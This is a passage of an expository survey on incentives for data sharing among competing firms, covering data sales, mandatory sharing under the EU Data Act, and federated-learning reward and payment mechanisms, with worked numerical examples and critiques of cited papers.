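Meng and colleagues prove that whenever both firms are willing to share, consumers gain too. At γ = 0.85, their formulas give consumers a gain of 31.6 from sharing and the two firms a combined loss of only 10.4. The firms have no reason to share at that loss, but a government could cover it with a payment of at least 10.4. A subsidy from firm 2 would require a commitment to pay, since firm 2 would prefer not to pay once it has the shared model.

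In *Cooperate to Compete*, Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham (2026) add payments between rivals to federated learning. Organisations choose how much synthetic data to generate for training, and those whose models have larger errors on their own data compensate those with smaller errors. The payments add up to zero if each pair of organisations competes equally strongly in both directions. In experiments with three image datasets, higher compensation led organisations to generate more data and raised their combined payoff, while stronger competition reduced both.

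### Sharing that lowers costs

Tsoy and Konstantinov's *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (NeurIPS 2023) models a similar market, but one in which data reduces costs. In its example, a few taxi companies in a city use trip data to schedule drivers. As a company gets more data, its cost per unit of service falls towards a minimum, and the part above the minimum is proportional to 1/n^β, where n is the number of data points. A larger β (beta) means an easier task, in which a moderate amount of data removes most of the avoidable cost.

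Two firms share all their data if each expects to gain. For each firm the condition is

if firms set prices: (2 − γ²) × own saving > γ × rival's saving

if firms set quantities: 2 × own saving > γ × rival's saving

The first line is Meng and colleagues' condition with cost savings in place of quality improvements. In this market, raising a product's value to consumers by one unit brings the same profit as cutting its production cost by one unit. The second line is easier to satisfy because competition is weaker when firms choose quantities.

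Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that a firm shares only with a rival that holds a large enough fraction of their combined data. The table gives the minimum fraction for several cases.

| | Easy task (β = 1) | Hard task (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5, firms set quantities | 33% | 31% |
| γ = 0.5, firms set prices | 35% | 32% |
| γ = 0.9, firms set quantities | 40% | 39% |
| γ = 0.9, firms set prices | 47% | 46% |

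When products are close substitutes, firms share data only if they have nearly equal amounts of it. Firms share somewhat more readily when tasks are harder, since even a firm with a lot of data benefits from more. In simulations with three and four firms, sharing groups were likewise smaller when products were more similar or tasks were easier.

### Exchanging unequal amounts of data

Firms that would refuse to share all their data may still agree to share part of it. Tsoy and Konstantinov model this as a bargain in which the firms maximise the product of their gains. The smaller firm shares all its data, and the larger firm shares just enough in return to make the smaller firm's saving (4 + γ²)/(4γ) times the larger firm's.

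Suppose the firms set quantities and have 30 and 10 units of data, with β = 1 and γ = 0.8. They would not share everything, because the smaller firm would then save nine times as much as the larger one, and the larger firm accepts a ratio of at most 2.5. In the bargain, the larger firm receives 10 units and gives about 1.4, less than 5% of its data, so the ratio is 1.45 and both firms gain. The larger firm in effect receives its subsidy in data instead of money. The same kind of exchange benefits both firms at any γ between 0 and 1, provided that data affect only a small part of their profit margins.

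Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, find a similar exchange for firms that compete on the accuracy of their models, such as hotel search sites. A firm's profit is its market share times its accuracy, where accuracy is the probability that a visitor accepts its offer. Under their contract, the firm with the most data receives everyone else's, and the others receive just enough to keep the ratios between the firms' accuracies unchanged. The firms' relative market shares then stay the same, and every firm's profit rises by the same percentage.

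For example, suppose a model trained on n units of data has an accuracy of n/(n + 10). Firms with 30 and 10 units start with accuracies of 75% and 50%. With all 40 units, the larger firm reaches 80%. The smaller firm then needs 53.3% to keep the ratio of their accuracies at 1.5, which takes 1.4 additional units. If the two firms are the only ones in the market, each firm's profit rises by 6.7%.

Unlike Meng and colleagues, Colin-Mourre and colleagues let firms keep and use the data they hide. They prove that hiding data still does not increase a firm's profit if additional data bring diminishing returns. In the example, a smaller firm that declared only 5 of its 10 units would get back 0.3 units instead of 1.4. It would also hurt its rival, which would receive 5 fewer units, but its own profit would be about 6% lower than if it had reported honestly, assuming customers choose in proportion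 to accuracy.

Using booking records from the travel site Expedia, they calculated that the contract would raise profits by 8% to 68%. The gains were largest for hard predictions and for firms with similar amounts of data. Returns in these records did not always diminish, but one firm hiding data by itself never gained more than 0.04%, and two firms hiding data at once gained at most 1.4%. The contract requires firms to deliver the records they declare, so they can't claim data they don't have, but they can still invent records because the contract treats all records as equally good.

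### A seller that competes with its own later sales

Rivalry between buyers also creates a problem for an outside seller. *Data sales and data dilution* (Liu, Ma and Veldkamp, 2025) studies the only seller of a data set that manufacturers use to lower their costs. In each period, each manufacturer is randomly paired with a competitor that makes the same product. A manufacturer with the data can undercut a competitor without it and make a profit, but if both have the data, competition drives both profits to zero. Each additional copy sold therefore makes the existing copies less valuable.

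A two-period example shows the seller's difficulty. Let n be the number of copies in circulation, in thousands, and suppose each copy is worth 2 − n to its owner in each period. Copies cost nothing to make, and money in the second period is worth as much as money in the first.

If the seller could commit to selling only in the first period, a buyer would pay 2(2 − n) for two periods of use. Revenue would be 2n(2 − n), which is highest at n = 1, so the seller would sell 1,000 copies at a price of 2.

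Without a binding promise, the seller can raise more revenue in the second period by selling another 500 copies at 0.5 each. It has already collected its money from the first 1,000 buyers, so it can ignore their losses. Those buyers would then get 1 from the data in the first period but only 0.5 in the second. They foresee this and refuse to pay more than 1.5.

The seller's best plan takes this reaction into account. Backward induction starts in the second period. If n₁ copies are already in circulation, the seller does best to sell (2 − n₁)/2 more, at a price of (2 − n₁)/2. First-period buyers expect this and will pay

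(2 − n₁) + (2 − n₁)/2 = 1.5(2 − n₁)

Total revenue is then

1.5n₁(2 − n₁) + (2 − n₁)²/4

which is highest at n₁ = 0.8.

| | First period | Second period | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding promise | 1,000 copies at 2 | No sales | 2,000 |
| No promise | 800 copies at 1.8 | 600 more at 0.6 | 1,800 |
| Subscription | 1,000 subscribers at 1 | 1,000 subscribers at 1 | 2,000 |

The seller loses a tenth of its revenue here, but the loss grows when the data last longer and both sides are patient. Liu and colleagues' model has no final period. If everyone in it values income one period later at 90% of the same income now, a seller that cannot commit earns 48% of what a committed seller would. If they value it at 99%, the seller earns only 18%.

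A contract that limits future sales would be hard to enforce. Liu and colleagues point out that the seller could rename the data set, combine its variables or add a little noise, and buyers would struggle to prove it was the same product. Each buyer might also wait for another to sue.

### What subscriptions change

With a subscription, the seller charges for each period separately. If it admits more subscribers in the second period, it has to lower the price for everyone, including those who subscribed in the first. The seller therefore bears the loss that additional copies cause, so it chooses 1,000 subscribers in both periods without promising anything.

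Higher revenue also gives the seller a reason to produce better data. Suppose that revenue is proportional to quality x and that producing quality x costs (x − 1)²/2, as in Liu and colleagues' model. With revenue and costs both in thousands, the seller chooses x = 2.8 if it sells copies and x = 3 if it sells subscriptions. Its profit is 3.42 from copies and 4 from subscriptions, so it will set up a subscription service if doing so costs less than 0.58.

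Subscriptions therefore limit the number of users but raise quality. Liu and colleagues find that total welfare is often higher with subscriptions, unless consumers switch very easily between goods. They conclude that regulators should worry less about high profits from data and more about too little investment in it. This conclusion depends on buyers losing access when they stop paying. A subscriber who can save a fixed data set needs to pay only once, so subscriptions work better for data that the seller updates or lets customers query without downloading.

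The same study examines 3,206 products on Datarade, an online data marketplace. Sellers offered 81% of them through subscriptions or other licences and 64% as one-off purchases, with about half available both ways. Products were more often available by licence when their likely buyers came from only a few industries, and so were more likely to compete with one another. Sellers with less venture funding offered one-off purchases more often, which fits the idea that firms short of cash want their money immediately. These are correlations, and sellers may also offer subscriptions because customers want regular updates.

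### Buyers who resell

Liu and colleagues assume that buyers cannot resell the data. In *Reselling Information*, Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2020) allow resale and find that the original seller earns a substantial amount from at most one buyer. After the first sale, both the seller and that buyer can supply the same data at no cost, and the seller's further earnings fall towards zero.

As a remedy, Ali and colleagues propose that the seller first sell tokens that have no value of their own, and release the data only after all the buyers have paid. They prove that this arrangement has an equilibrium in which the seller earns as much as it would if resale were prohibited. The threat of resale helps sustain this equilibrium.

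### Mandatory sharing

If rivalry keeps firms from sharing data, a government can require them to share it. Jorzik, Kirchhof and Mueller-Langer (2023), in *Industrial data sharing and data readiness*, study such a rule, motivated by the European Union's Data Act. Jorzik is affiliated with the carmaker BMW and Heidelberg University.

In their model, a manufacturer chooses an effort e, which also determines the quality of its data. Effort costs e²/2 and produces ke units of data, where k measures how well the manufacturer can handle data. Each unit is worth 1 to the manufacturer if it keeps the data to itself. If it shares them, each unit is worth s to it, and it also receives a price p from the recipient. When the recipient is a competitor, s is likely to be below 1. The manufacturer's payoffs are

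keeping the data: ke − e²/2

sharing the data: (s + p)ke − e²/2

The manufacturer chooses quality e = k if it keeps the data and e = k(s + p) if it shares them, so it shares voluntarily only if s + p is at least 1. If the required minimum is small, a mandate to share therefore lowers an unwilling manufacturer's quality from k to k(s + p).

Jorzik and colleagues also argue that the manufacturer will produce no data at all if the required minimum exceeds k²(s + p), the amount it would choose to supply if it had to share but faced no minimum. They conclude that a mandate can never raise quality. But the manufacturer could also supply exactly the minimum, and this remains profitable up to twice that amount. Take k = 1, s = 0.6 and p = 0.2, and suppose that the recipient gets a benefit of 0.75e² before paying for the data:

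| Required minimum | Quality | Manufacturer's payoff | Recipient's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest minimum lowers quality but still raises the total, because a second firm can now use the data. A minimum of 1.2 raises both quality and the total. With a minimum of 1.7, the manufacturer would lose money on any data it produced, so it produces none. To set the minimum well, a regulator would need to know k and s, which differ between firms.

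The effect of a mandate also depends on the price. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for the Data Act requires manufacturers to give users, free of charge, the data their products generate. With p = 0 and a minimum of 0.5, quality in the example falls to 0.6 and the total to 0.45, which is less than without a mandate. Jorzik and colleagues list a low price among the conditions for a mandate to raise welfare, but their formula implies that a higher price makes a welfare gain easier to achieve, up to the price at which the manufacturer would share voluntarily.

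## Federated learning without payments: model accuracy as the reward

Rival firms cannot always pay each other subsidies. Hospitals, for example, may face legal limits on selling patient records, as Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) note in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*. In federated learning, the server can offer the trained model as a reward instead. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, treat the server as a leader that announces how accurate a model each contributor will get back for a given amount of data. The contributors then choose how much data to collect. The paper's main example is a government agency that requires makers of self-driving cars to share their driving data.

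### What a firm collects alone

Suppose a model trained on m data points has an accuracy of

a(m) = A − 2√(k/m)

or zero if this is negative. A is the accuracy that unlimited data would give, and k measures how difficult the task is. Each unit of accuracy is worth 1 to a firm and each data point costs it c, so its net benefit is a(m) − cm. One more point raises accuracy by √k/m^1.5. The firm stops collecting when this equals c, which gives

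m = k^(1/3)/c^(2/3)

net benefit = A − 3(kc)^(1/3)

With A = 0.95, k = 1 and c = 0.001, a firm working alone collects 100 points at a cost of 0.1. Its model reaches an accuracy of 0.75, so its net benefit is 0.65.

If the formula for net benefit gives a negative number, the firm does better by collecting nothing. The task is therefore worthwhile for a single firm only if 3(kc)^(1/3) is at most A, or

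c ≤ A³/(27k)

Karimireddy and colleagues print this limit as A³/(3k), which is nine times the correct value. In the example, the correct limit is 0.032 and the printed one is 0.286. At a cost of 0.1 per data point, the printed limit implies that the firm should take on the task. The firm would then spend 0.46 to collect 4.6 points and get an accuracy of only 0.02.

### Why free sharing adds no data

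Standard federated learning gives every participant the model trained on everyone's contributions. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the participants then collect no more data in total than the one with the lowest costs would have collected alone. They call this catastrophic free-riding. Let M be the amount that the cheapest firm would collect alone. The argument has four steps:

- At a total of M, one more point raises accuracy by exactly the cheapest firm's cost per point, which is why that firm would stop there.
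- If the total is below M, the cheapest firm gains by bringing it up to M. The points already in the pool are as useful to it as its own.
- If the total is above M, the last points are worth less to each firm than they cost even the cheapest one. Any firm that contributes would gain by cutting back.
- At a total of M, any firm with higher costs would save more by cutting back than it would lose in accuracy. Only the cheapest firm therefore contributes.

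Ten firms with equal costs of 0.001 collect a total of 100 points and get an accuracy of 0.75. Because their costs are equal, the theory doesn't determine who collects the points. One firm may collect all 100, or each may collect 10.

Free sharing drastically reduces the amount of data, but it raises the firms' average net benefit from 0.65 to 0.74, because for a tenth of the combined cost they get the same accuracy as they would alone.

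### The reward curve

To make firms collect more, Karimireddy and colleagues propose accuracy shaping, in which a firm gets the benefit of others' data only if it contributes enough itself. Write m* for the amount a firm would collect alone and D for the total that the others contribute. A firm that contributes m points receives a model with an accuracy of

- a(m), if m is at most m*
- a(m*) + (c + ε)(m − m*), if m is between m* and m_max
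- a(m + D), if m is m_max or more

Here ε is a small positive number. In the first part of the curve, the firm gets only what it could have trained itself. In the middle part, each additional data point raises accuracy by just enough to cover its cost. In the last part, the firm gets the full model. The middle part reaches the full model's accuracy when the firm contributes m_max data points. To produce a less accurate model, the server can train on only some of the data or add noise.

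When all ten firms contribute the same amount m, the middle and last parts meet where

0.75 + 0.001(m − 100) = 0.95 − 2/√(10m)

The solution is about 261 points per firm, or 2,608 in total. The table shows one firm's options when the other nine contribute 261 each and ε is negligible.

| Firm's points | Others' points behind its model | Accuracy | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.050 | 0.617 |
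| 100 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.100 | 0.650 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.850 | 0.200 | 0.650 |
| 250 | 1,350 | 0.900 | 0.250 | 0.650 |
| 261 | 2,348 | 0.911 | 0.261 | 0.650 |
| 400 | 2,348 | 0.912 | 0.400 | 0.512 |

Without ε, the firm would be indifferent between all amounts from 100 to 261. If the server instead raises accuracy for each point by 1% more than that point's cost, every firm contributes 259 points and has a net benefit of 0.652. Beyond the middle part, another point raises accuracy by less than a hundredth of its cost, so the firm stops contributing.

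No other rule can collect more data without payments. A firm joins only if its net benefit is at least the 0.65 it could get alone, and the best reward the server can offer is the model trained on all the data. If a firm had to contribute more than 261 points, even that model would leave it with less than 0.65. Karimireddy and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their proof assumes that under any competing rule, a firm's net benefit would rise steadily as it contributed more, up to the amount it chooses. The benefit could fall and rise again before that amount, so the proof needs the participation argument above instead of that assumption.

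At equilibrium every firm receives the full model. The threat of a worse model makes firms contribute, but the server never has to carry it out.

### Who gains from the additional data

The firms gain almost nothing from accuracy shaping. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, as ε approaches zero, each firm's net benefit approaches what it would get by working alone. Everything the firms could have gained by sharing goes into collecting more data. The paper argues that the extra data benefits the people who use the models, such as passengers in safer cars.

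The result also means a firm keeps the benefit of reducing its own costs. If one of the ten firms halved its cost per point, its net benefit would rise from 0.65 to 0.71, as it would if the firm worked alone, and it would contribute about 400 points.

The firms themselves would prefer other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Total points | Accuracy | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm works alone | 1,000 | 0.750 | 0.65 |
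| Free sharing | 100 | 0.750 | 0.74 |
| One-for-one exchange | 464 | 0.857 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy shaping | 2,608 | 0.911 | 0.65 |

Hakim and colleagues propose a one-for-one exchange, in which each pair of participants swaps equal amounts of data, up to the smaller of their two collections. A firm that collects one more point receives one from each of the other nine firms, provided they have collected at least as much. It therefore collects until the benefit of ten more points equals the cost of collecting one, which happens at 46.4 points per firm. In this example, the resulting total of 464 also maximises the firms' combined net benefit.

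The exchange has other equilibria, because a firm gains little by collecting more than its partners. In the example, any equal amount between 10 and 46.4 points per firm is an equilibrium, and the lowest yields only 100 points, the same as free sharing. Hakim and colleagues therefore have participants report their costs and benefits to a mechanism that recommends the highest equilibrium. They prove that no other outcome could make one participant better off without making another worse off.

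Honest reporting is also an equilibrium if the mechanism can enforce its recommendations. It could, for example, exchange no data with anyone who delivers less than the recommended amount and give no credit for delivering more. Without enforcement, a firm can gain by understating how much it is willing to collect. The others then collect more to compensate, and the firm collects more than it reported to trade for their additional data.

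Accuracy shaping may result in too much data or too little, depending on how much consumers value accuracy. Compared with free sharing, it lowers the ten firms' combined net benefit by 0.9. Consumers' gains outweigh this loss if they value accuracy at least 56% as much as the firms do. But the full 2,608 data points would be the efficient total only if consumers valued accuracy about 12 times as much as the firms do.

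Mechanisms that use payments can also lead participants to contribute too much data. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) studies payments based on the Shapley value, which averages what a participant adds to every possible smaller group. Data are worth more to small groups that have little, so these payments reward participants for more than their data add to the full group. In a test with three clients and images of handwritten digits, the Shapley payments produced slightly higher accuracy than payments designed to maximise total welfare. When each image was costly to contribute, however, welfare was lower and some clients did better by leaving.

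### When the server does not know the costs

The server must know what a data point costs each firm to set the slope of the reward curve. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that anyone can estimate the cost of driving a car to collect data, but that other costs may be trade secrets. In an appendix, they consider firms whose cost is either low or high, where the server knows only the probability of each cost.

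Suppose the two possible costs per point are 0.001 and 0.002, and the other firms contribute 2,000 points in total. If the server knew a firm's cost, it could get 258 points from a low-cost firm and 168 from a high-cost one, and give both the full model. But if it offers the full model for 168 points to any firm that claims high costs, a low-cost firm will claim them too, because doing so raises its net benefit from 0.65 to 0.74.

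The server can deter low-cost firms from claiming high costs by offering a worse model to any firm that makes that claim, much as the best contract menu assigns lower quality to high-cost producers. It can also ask every firm for 168 points and let the low-cost firms keep the difference, which economists call an information rent.

| | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 100 points, accuracy 0.75 | 63 points, accuracy 0.70 |
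| Server knows the costs | 258 points, accuracy 0.91 | 168 points, accuracy 0.91 |
| Worse model for high-cost firms | 258 points, accuracy 0.91 | 78 points, accuracy 0.73 |
| Same terms for all | 168 points, accuracy 0.91 | 168 points, accuracy 0.91 |

Offering high-cost firms a worse model brings in more data than equal terms when low-cost firms are common, but less when they are rare. When half the firms have low costs, both options yield an average of about 168 data points per firm, compared with 213 if the server knew the costs. If the server offers high-cost firms a worse model, it must deliver that model, even though the full one would cost it nothing more.

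The formula that Karimireddy and colleagues print for choosing between these options mistakenly uses the high cost where the derivation requires the difference between the two costs. In the example, a server following this formula would give high-cost firms a worse model whenever at least a third of firms have low costs, but the correct threshold is about half. If 40% of firms have low costs, the server would collect an average of 150 points per firm instead of 168.

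### Tasks that no firm can afford alone

Sharing could be most valuable when a task is too expensive for any single firm. In the ten-firm example, at a cost of 0.05 per point, any firm that attempted the task alone would lose at least 0.16.

Karimireddy and colleagues state that free sharing produces no data in such cases. This is true if one firm has lower costs than all the others, because that firm would have to collect all the data itself. But firms with equal costs can divide the collection among themselves. If each of the ten firms contributes 0.74 data points (the model treats data as continuous), accuracy reaches 0.21 and each firm has a net benefit of 0.18. A firm that stopped contributing would save 0.037 but lose 0.040 in accuracy, so this is also an equilibrium.

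With accuracy shaping, the ten firms would collect 158 points and reach an accuracy of 0.79. Each would spend almost exactly as much on collecting data as the model is worth to it. In a second equilibrium, no firm collects anything, because a firm has no reason to start when the server has no data from other firms to share with it.

This second equilibrium contradicts the paper's theorem that accuracy shaping always has exactly one. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge the no-data equilibrium in a remark, but consider it unlikely in practice because firms would be worse off in it. But by their own result on net benefits, firms are hardly better off in the equilibrium with data.

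They also suggest that the server commit to contributing some data itself, which does solve the problem. In the example, slightly more than 3.1 points from the server are enough. One firm then gains by collecting data even if no other firm does, and its contribution gives the others a reason to join.

### A server that forgives

Accuracy shaping works only if the server follows its announced rule. Suppose a firm contributes 10 points instead of 261. The server already has the other firms' data, so it could give this firm the full model at no additional cost. A government agency that wants safer cars would have good reason to do so. If firms expect this leniency, they will choose their contributions as they would under free sharing, and the total will fall back to 100 points. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the server always follows its rule.

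They also assume that firms send their actual data to the server, which can count the points. According to the paper, a server that never sees the data, as in ordinary federated learning, would need some way to detect fakes. Even a server that receives the data may have trouble recognising copies. If a firm collected 100 points and copied some of them to reach 261, it would get an accuracy of about 0.91 at a cost of only 0.1, raising its net benefit to 0.81. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, address this kind of manipulation by valuing contributions with test data that the contributors have not seen.

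Counting points also makes sense only if all points are equally useful. *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange* (2026) observes that one-for-one exchange has the same limitation, since it balances the quantity of data and not its value. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) criticises earlier exchange models for leaving out competition. Accuracy shaping leaves it out too, so a carmaker that competes with the other nine might refuse to join.

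### Clients who leave when the shared model does not help

When all data come from the same source, a model trained on everyone's data is at least as good as one trained on a single firm's. This isn't guaranteed when participants' data differ, and a hospital with unusual patients may do better with its own model. In *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulate clients who compare the shared model with their own in every round, using data they have set aside. Each client contributes an update only if the shared model is more accurate.

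Under this rule, standard federated averaging (FedAvg) nearly collapses. The first shared model averages very different local models, so many clients reject it. The server then has fewer updates to average, and the next shared model is worse.

The paper's alternative, FedUCA, lets clients influence how much weight their models receive in the average. Each client estimates how accurate the shared model would be on its own data at different weights. It sends the server a summary of this curve and the minimum accuracy it would accept. The server looks for weights that meet as many of these minimums as it can. The table shows results for two sets of small photographs, one with 10 categories and the other with 100. IncFL is an earlier method that also tries to keep clients from leaving.

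| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 participation | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 17% | 11% | 4% | 2% |
| IncFL | 32% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| FedUCA | 67% | 53% | 43% | 54% |

FedAvg's poor start explains part of the gap. When Yashwanth and colleagues forced all clients to take part in the first five rounds, FedAvg reached 48% on CIFAR-10 and 34% on CIFAR-100. FedUCA still did better without forcing clients to take part, although almost half of them stayed out in a typical round.

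The server in FedUCA calculates several sets of weights and averages them. On CIFAR-10, participation was 53% with five sets and 29% with one, and Yashwanth and colleagues attribute the increase to the averaging. But clients receive a model based only on the averaged weights, and the server could have chosen those same weights as a single set. The version with one set also drops a requirement that keeps clients' weights balanced across sets, so the comparison changes two things. The method also depends on clients honestly reporting the accuracy they demand, because a client might get a model better suited to its own data by overstating it.

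FedUCA does not model the cost of collecting data, which drives free-riding in the ten-firm example. Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026) include this cost in *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*. In each training round, clients also adjust how much data they use, in small steps towards a higher payoff. If the payoffs meet certain conditions, these amounts converge to a unique Nash equilibrium while the model is still training.

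In one test on handwritten digits, five clients could contribute up to 18,000, 15,000, 13,000, 8,000 and 6,000 images. Within about 1,000 rounds, the three with the highest limits were contributing their maximum, a total of 46,000 images, and the other two were contributing nothing. Benefits and costs were both proportional to the amount of data, which favours all-or-nothing choices. The server still sends the shared model to the two clients that contribute nothing, so the method finds a stable level of free-riding but gives clients no new reason to contribute.

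In another test, Maleki and colleagues counted each client's benefit as a loss to all the others. They report that two clients raised their data contributions to the maximum while three dropped out. This cannot be an equilibrium of the game they describe, because a client gains from adding data only if its own benefit exceeds the combined benefit to all the others, and two clients cannot both meet that condition.

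## Federated learning with payments: clients who do not do the work

A server with money can buy its clients' training effort instead of relying on accuracy shaping. But it receives only a model update from each client, a long list of numbers that does not show how much work went into it.

### Buying computing power

Sarikaya and Ercetin (2019), in *Motivating Workers in Federated Learning*, consider a server that spends a budget B on computing power from K phones. In each round of training the server waits for every update, so the slowest phone determines how long the round takes. The server sets a price p per unit of computing power, and each worker chooses an amount x. The payoffs are

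worker: px − λx²

server's cost: V × expected length of the round + total payments

V measures how much the server values speed, and λ depends on the phone's chip and the size of the task. The worker has the same payoff as the producer in the first example, so it supplies x = p/(2λ), up to the phone's maximum.

Each worker then receives px = p²/(2λ) and bears half of that as a cost. If V is large enough, the server spends its whole budget. With identical workers, each receives B/K, which gives

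p = √(2λB/K)

If workers differ, the server has to search for the best prices numerically.

Adding workers brings in more varied data, but each worker gets less money and the server waits longer for the slowest one. Sarikaya and Ercetin assume that computing times follow an exponential distribution, so the slowest of K identical workers takes, on average, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K times as long as a single worker. Lower pay also slows each worker. Together, these effects make each round 1.74 times as long when the number of workers rises from 10 to 20, so the increase saves time only if training then needs at least 42% fewer rounds. In their simulations with handwritten digits, total training time first fell and then rose as they added workers. The best number of workers was higher when the budget was larger or the target error lower.

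The server pays for computing power but observes only each update's arrival time. A late update may come from an unlucky worker or one that used less power than it sold, and an early update may come from a fast worker or one that skipped the training.

### Paying for data and privacy loss

Computing power is only one of the goods that servers buy in these games. *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* also lists training data, local accuracy and privacy. Liu and Wang (2026), in *FEDBUD*, combine two of these. Each client chooses the number of data points D that it trains on and a privacy parameter ε, where a higher ε means less noise in its update. The server chooses a reward R for each round, which the clients share. The payoffs are

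client: R × ln(Dε)/Φ − αD² − βε²

server's cost: γR + A × (sum over clients of 1/ε²)/(total data)²

Φ (phi) is the sum of ln(Dε) over all clients, α and β measure the client's costs of data and privacy loss, and γ is the weight the server puts on money. A is larger in later rounds because less training remains to correct the effects of noise. Each client also has a limit on its total D² and total ε² over all training rounds.

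A client cannot see what the others choose, so it treats Φ as fixed, much as the sellers in Share's mean-field approximation treat their average. One more data point brings it R/(ΦD) and costs it 2αD. The same reasoning applies to ε, so

D = √(R/(2Φα))

ε = √(R/(2Φβ))

To stay within its limits, the client keeps a running tally of how far it has exceeded its average allowance per round. It adds this tally to α or β, so it behaves as if data or privacy had become more expensive.

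The server substitutes these responses into its own cost. Since D² and ε² are both proportional to R, the noise term becomes G/R², where G depends on the clients' costs. The server's cost γR + G/R² is lowest at

R = (2G/γ)^(1/3)

The server and clients repeat these calculations until Φ matches the clients' choices. Liu and Wang prove that such a Φ exists. Their formulas also imply that each round has only one, because clients supply less when Φ is higher.

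In an experiment with 100 clients and the CIFAR-10 photographs, the reward settled near 76,300 per round after 50 to 60 rounds, with D at about 40 and ε at about 21. Under the usual definition of differential privacy, this ε lets an update be almost a billion times as likely with a person's record as without it, which gives hardly any protection. Fixed or random rewards cost the server more, and clients earned less when their own choices were fixed or random. Liu and Wang say this verifies a Nash equilibrium, but comparing a few alternatives can't rule out all the others.

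They also varied the weight on money:

| Weight γ | Total payment (millions) | Final loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻¹¹ | 38.2 | 0.001354 |
| 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 78.4 | 0.001347 |
| 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 398.8 | 0.001337 |

Raising the payment tenfold reduced the loss by only 1.3%. Liu and Wang explain that the model was already nearly as good as it could get, but the formulas suggest another cause. If clients could respond freely, dividing γ by ten would slightly more than double the payment. The payment rises tenfold if clients have already reached their limits on data and privacy loss. Their tallies then grow until they supply no more than before, and the server responds to their apparently higher costs by raising the reward again.

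FEDBUD also has no step where the server checks that clients trained on the data they reported. If the 100 clients were identical, each would receive 763 per round at the settled values and bear a cost of at most 114. A client that did no training could avoid that cost and still be paid. If it also claimed ten times as much data, its pay would rise to about 1,021.

### How often the server must catch a shirker

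Suppose a server pays a client 2 per unit of work, each unit costs the client 1, and the client claims 10 units. An honest client earns 20 − 10 = 10. A client that does nothing keeps the full 20 unless the server catches it, in which case it loses its pay and owes a fine F. If the chance of detection is d, the shirker expects 20(1 − d) − dF. Honest work pays at least as well if

d ≥ 10/(20 + F)

| Fine | Chance of detection needed |
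|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 30 | 20% |
| 80 | 10% |
| 180 | 5% |

If the server never checks, no price makes honest work the better choice, because a shirker receives the same pay. If the server might detect shirking, higher pay helps because the client has more to lose. To deter shirking, the chance of detection must be at least the cost of the work divided by the sum of the pay and the fine. Sarikaya and Ercetin's workers spend half of their pay on computing, so without a fine the server would have to catch half of the shirkers. FEDBUD's clients spend at most 15% of theirs, so a 15% chance of detection would deter a client that reports the usual amounts, but deterring one that claims ten times as much data would take a 36% chance.

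The condition also covers clients that do part of the work, if the chance of detection is proportional to the share they skip. If small shortfalls are less likely to be detected than that, clients do best by skipping a little.

High fines can reduce the need for frequent detection, but they become a problem when the server accuses honest clients by mistake. If the fine is F and the server falsely accuses an honest client with probability f, the detection probability d must exceed f by at least 10/(20 + F) to deter free-riding, and an honest client expects to earn only 10 − f(20 + F). With a fine of 180 and a 5% rate of false accusations, an honest client earns nothing on average. The server must also be able to collect the fine, for example from a deposit.

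Checking requires commitment as well. Suppose a check costs the server 2 and always reveals missing work, and the server keeps the fine of 30. If all clients are honest, the server would rather save the 2, and clients who foresee this will shirk. Without commitment, both sides therefore randomize in equilibrium, with the server checking 20% of the time and clients shirking 4% of the time. Catching a shirker gains the server 50, so at that rate a check brings in 2 on average, exactly what it costs. If the server can commit to checking slightly more than 20% of the time, clients always work. *A Reliable Vertical Federated Learning Framework for Traffic State Estimation* (2025) models a similar contest, in which one party chooses how often to inspect and the other chooses how often to be lazy.

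### Finding out whether a client trained

Detection rates for free-riders vary during training. In *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026), the server estimates each client's contribution from that client's updates and flags outliers. In tests with one free-rider among five clients, this worked well in the middle and late phases, but early on it missed more free-riders and sometimes flagged honest clients. A server using this method could hold back early payments until it had better evidence.

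*Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2026) scored updates by their similarity to the average update. This became less reliable towards the end of training, because honest updates shrink as the model approaches its final form and were harder to distinguish from worthless ones. The paper also compared paying clients in proportion to their scores with a method that hides the scores for privacy and pays everyone above a threshold equally. Clients that contributed nothing useful captured about 2.4 times as large a share of the rewards under the threshold as under proportional payment.

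The server can also base pay on agreement between clients. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, compare clients' answers to many small questions, such as whether a given number in the model should go up or down. Two clients earn a point when their answers to the same question match and lose a point when their answers to two different questions match. Suppose both answers are equally common and clients that train are right 80% of the time. Their answers match 68% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different questions, so each client earns an average of 0.18 points per question. A client that guesses matches half the time in both cases and earns zero on average.

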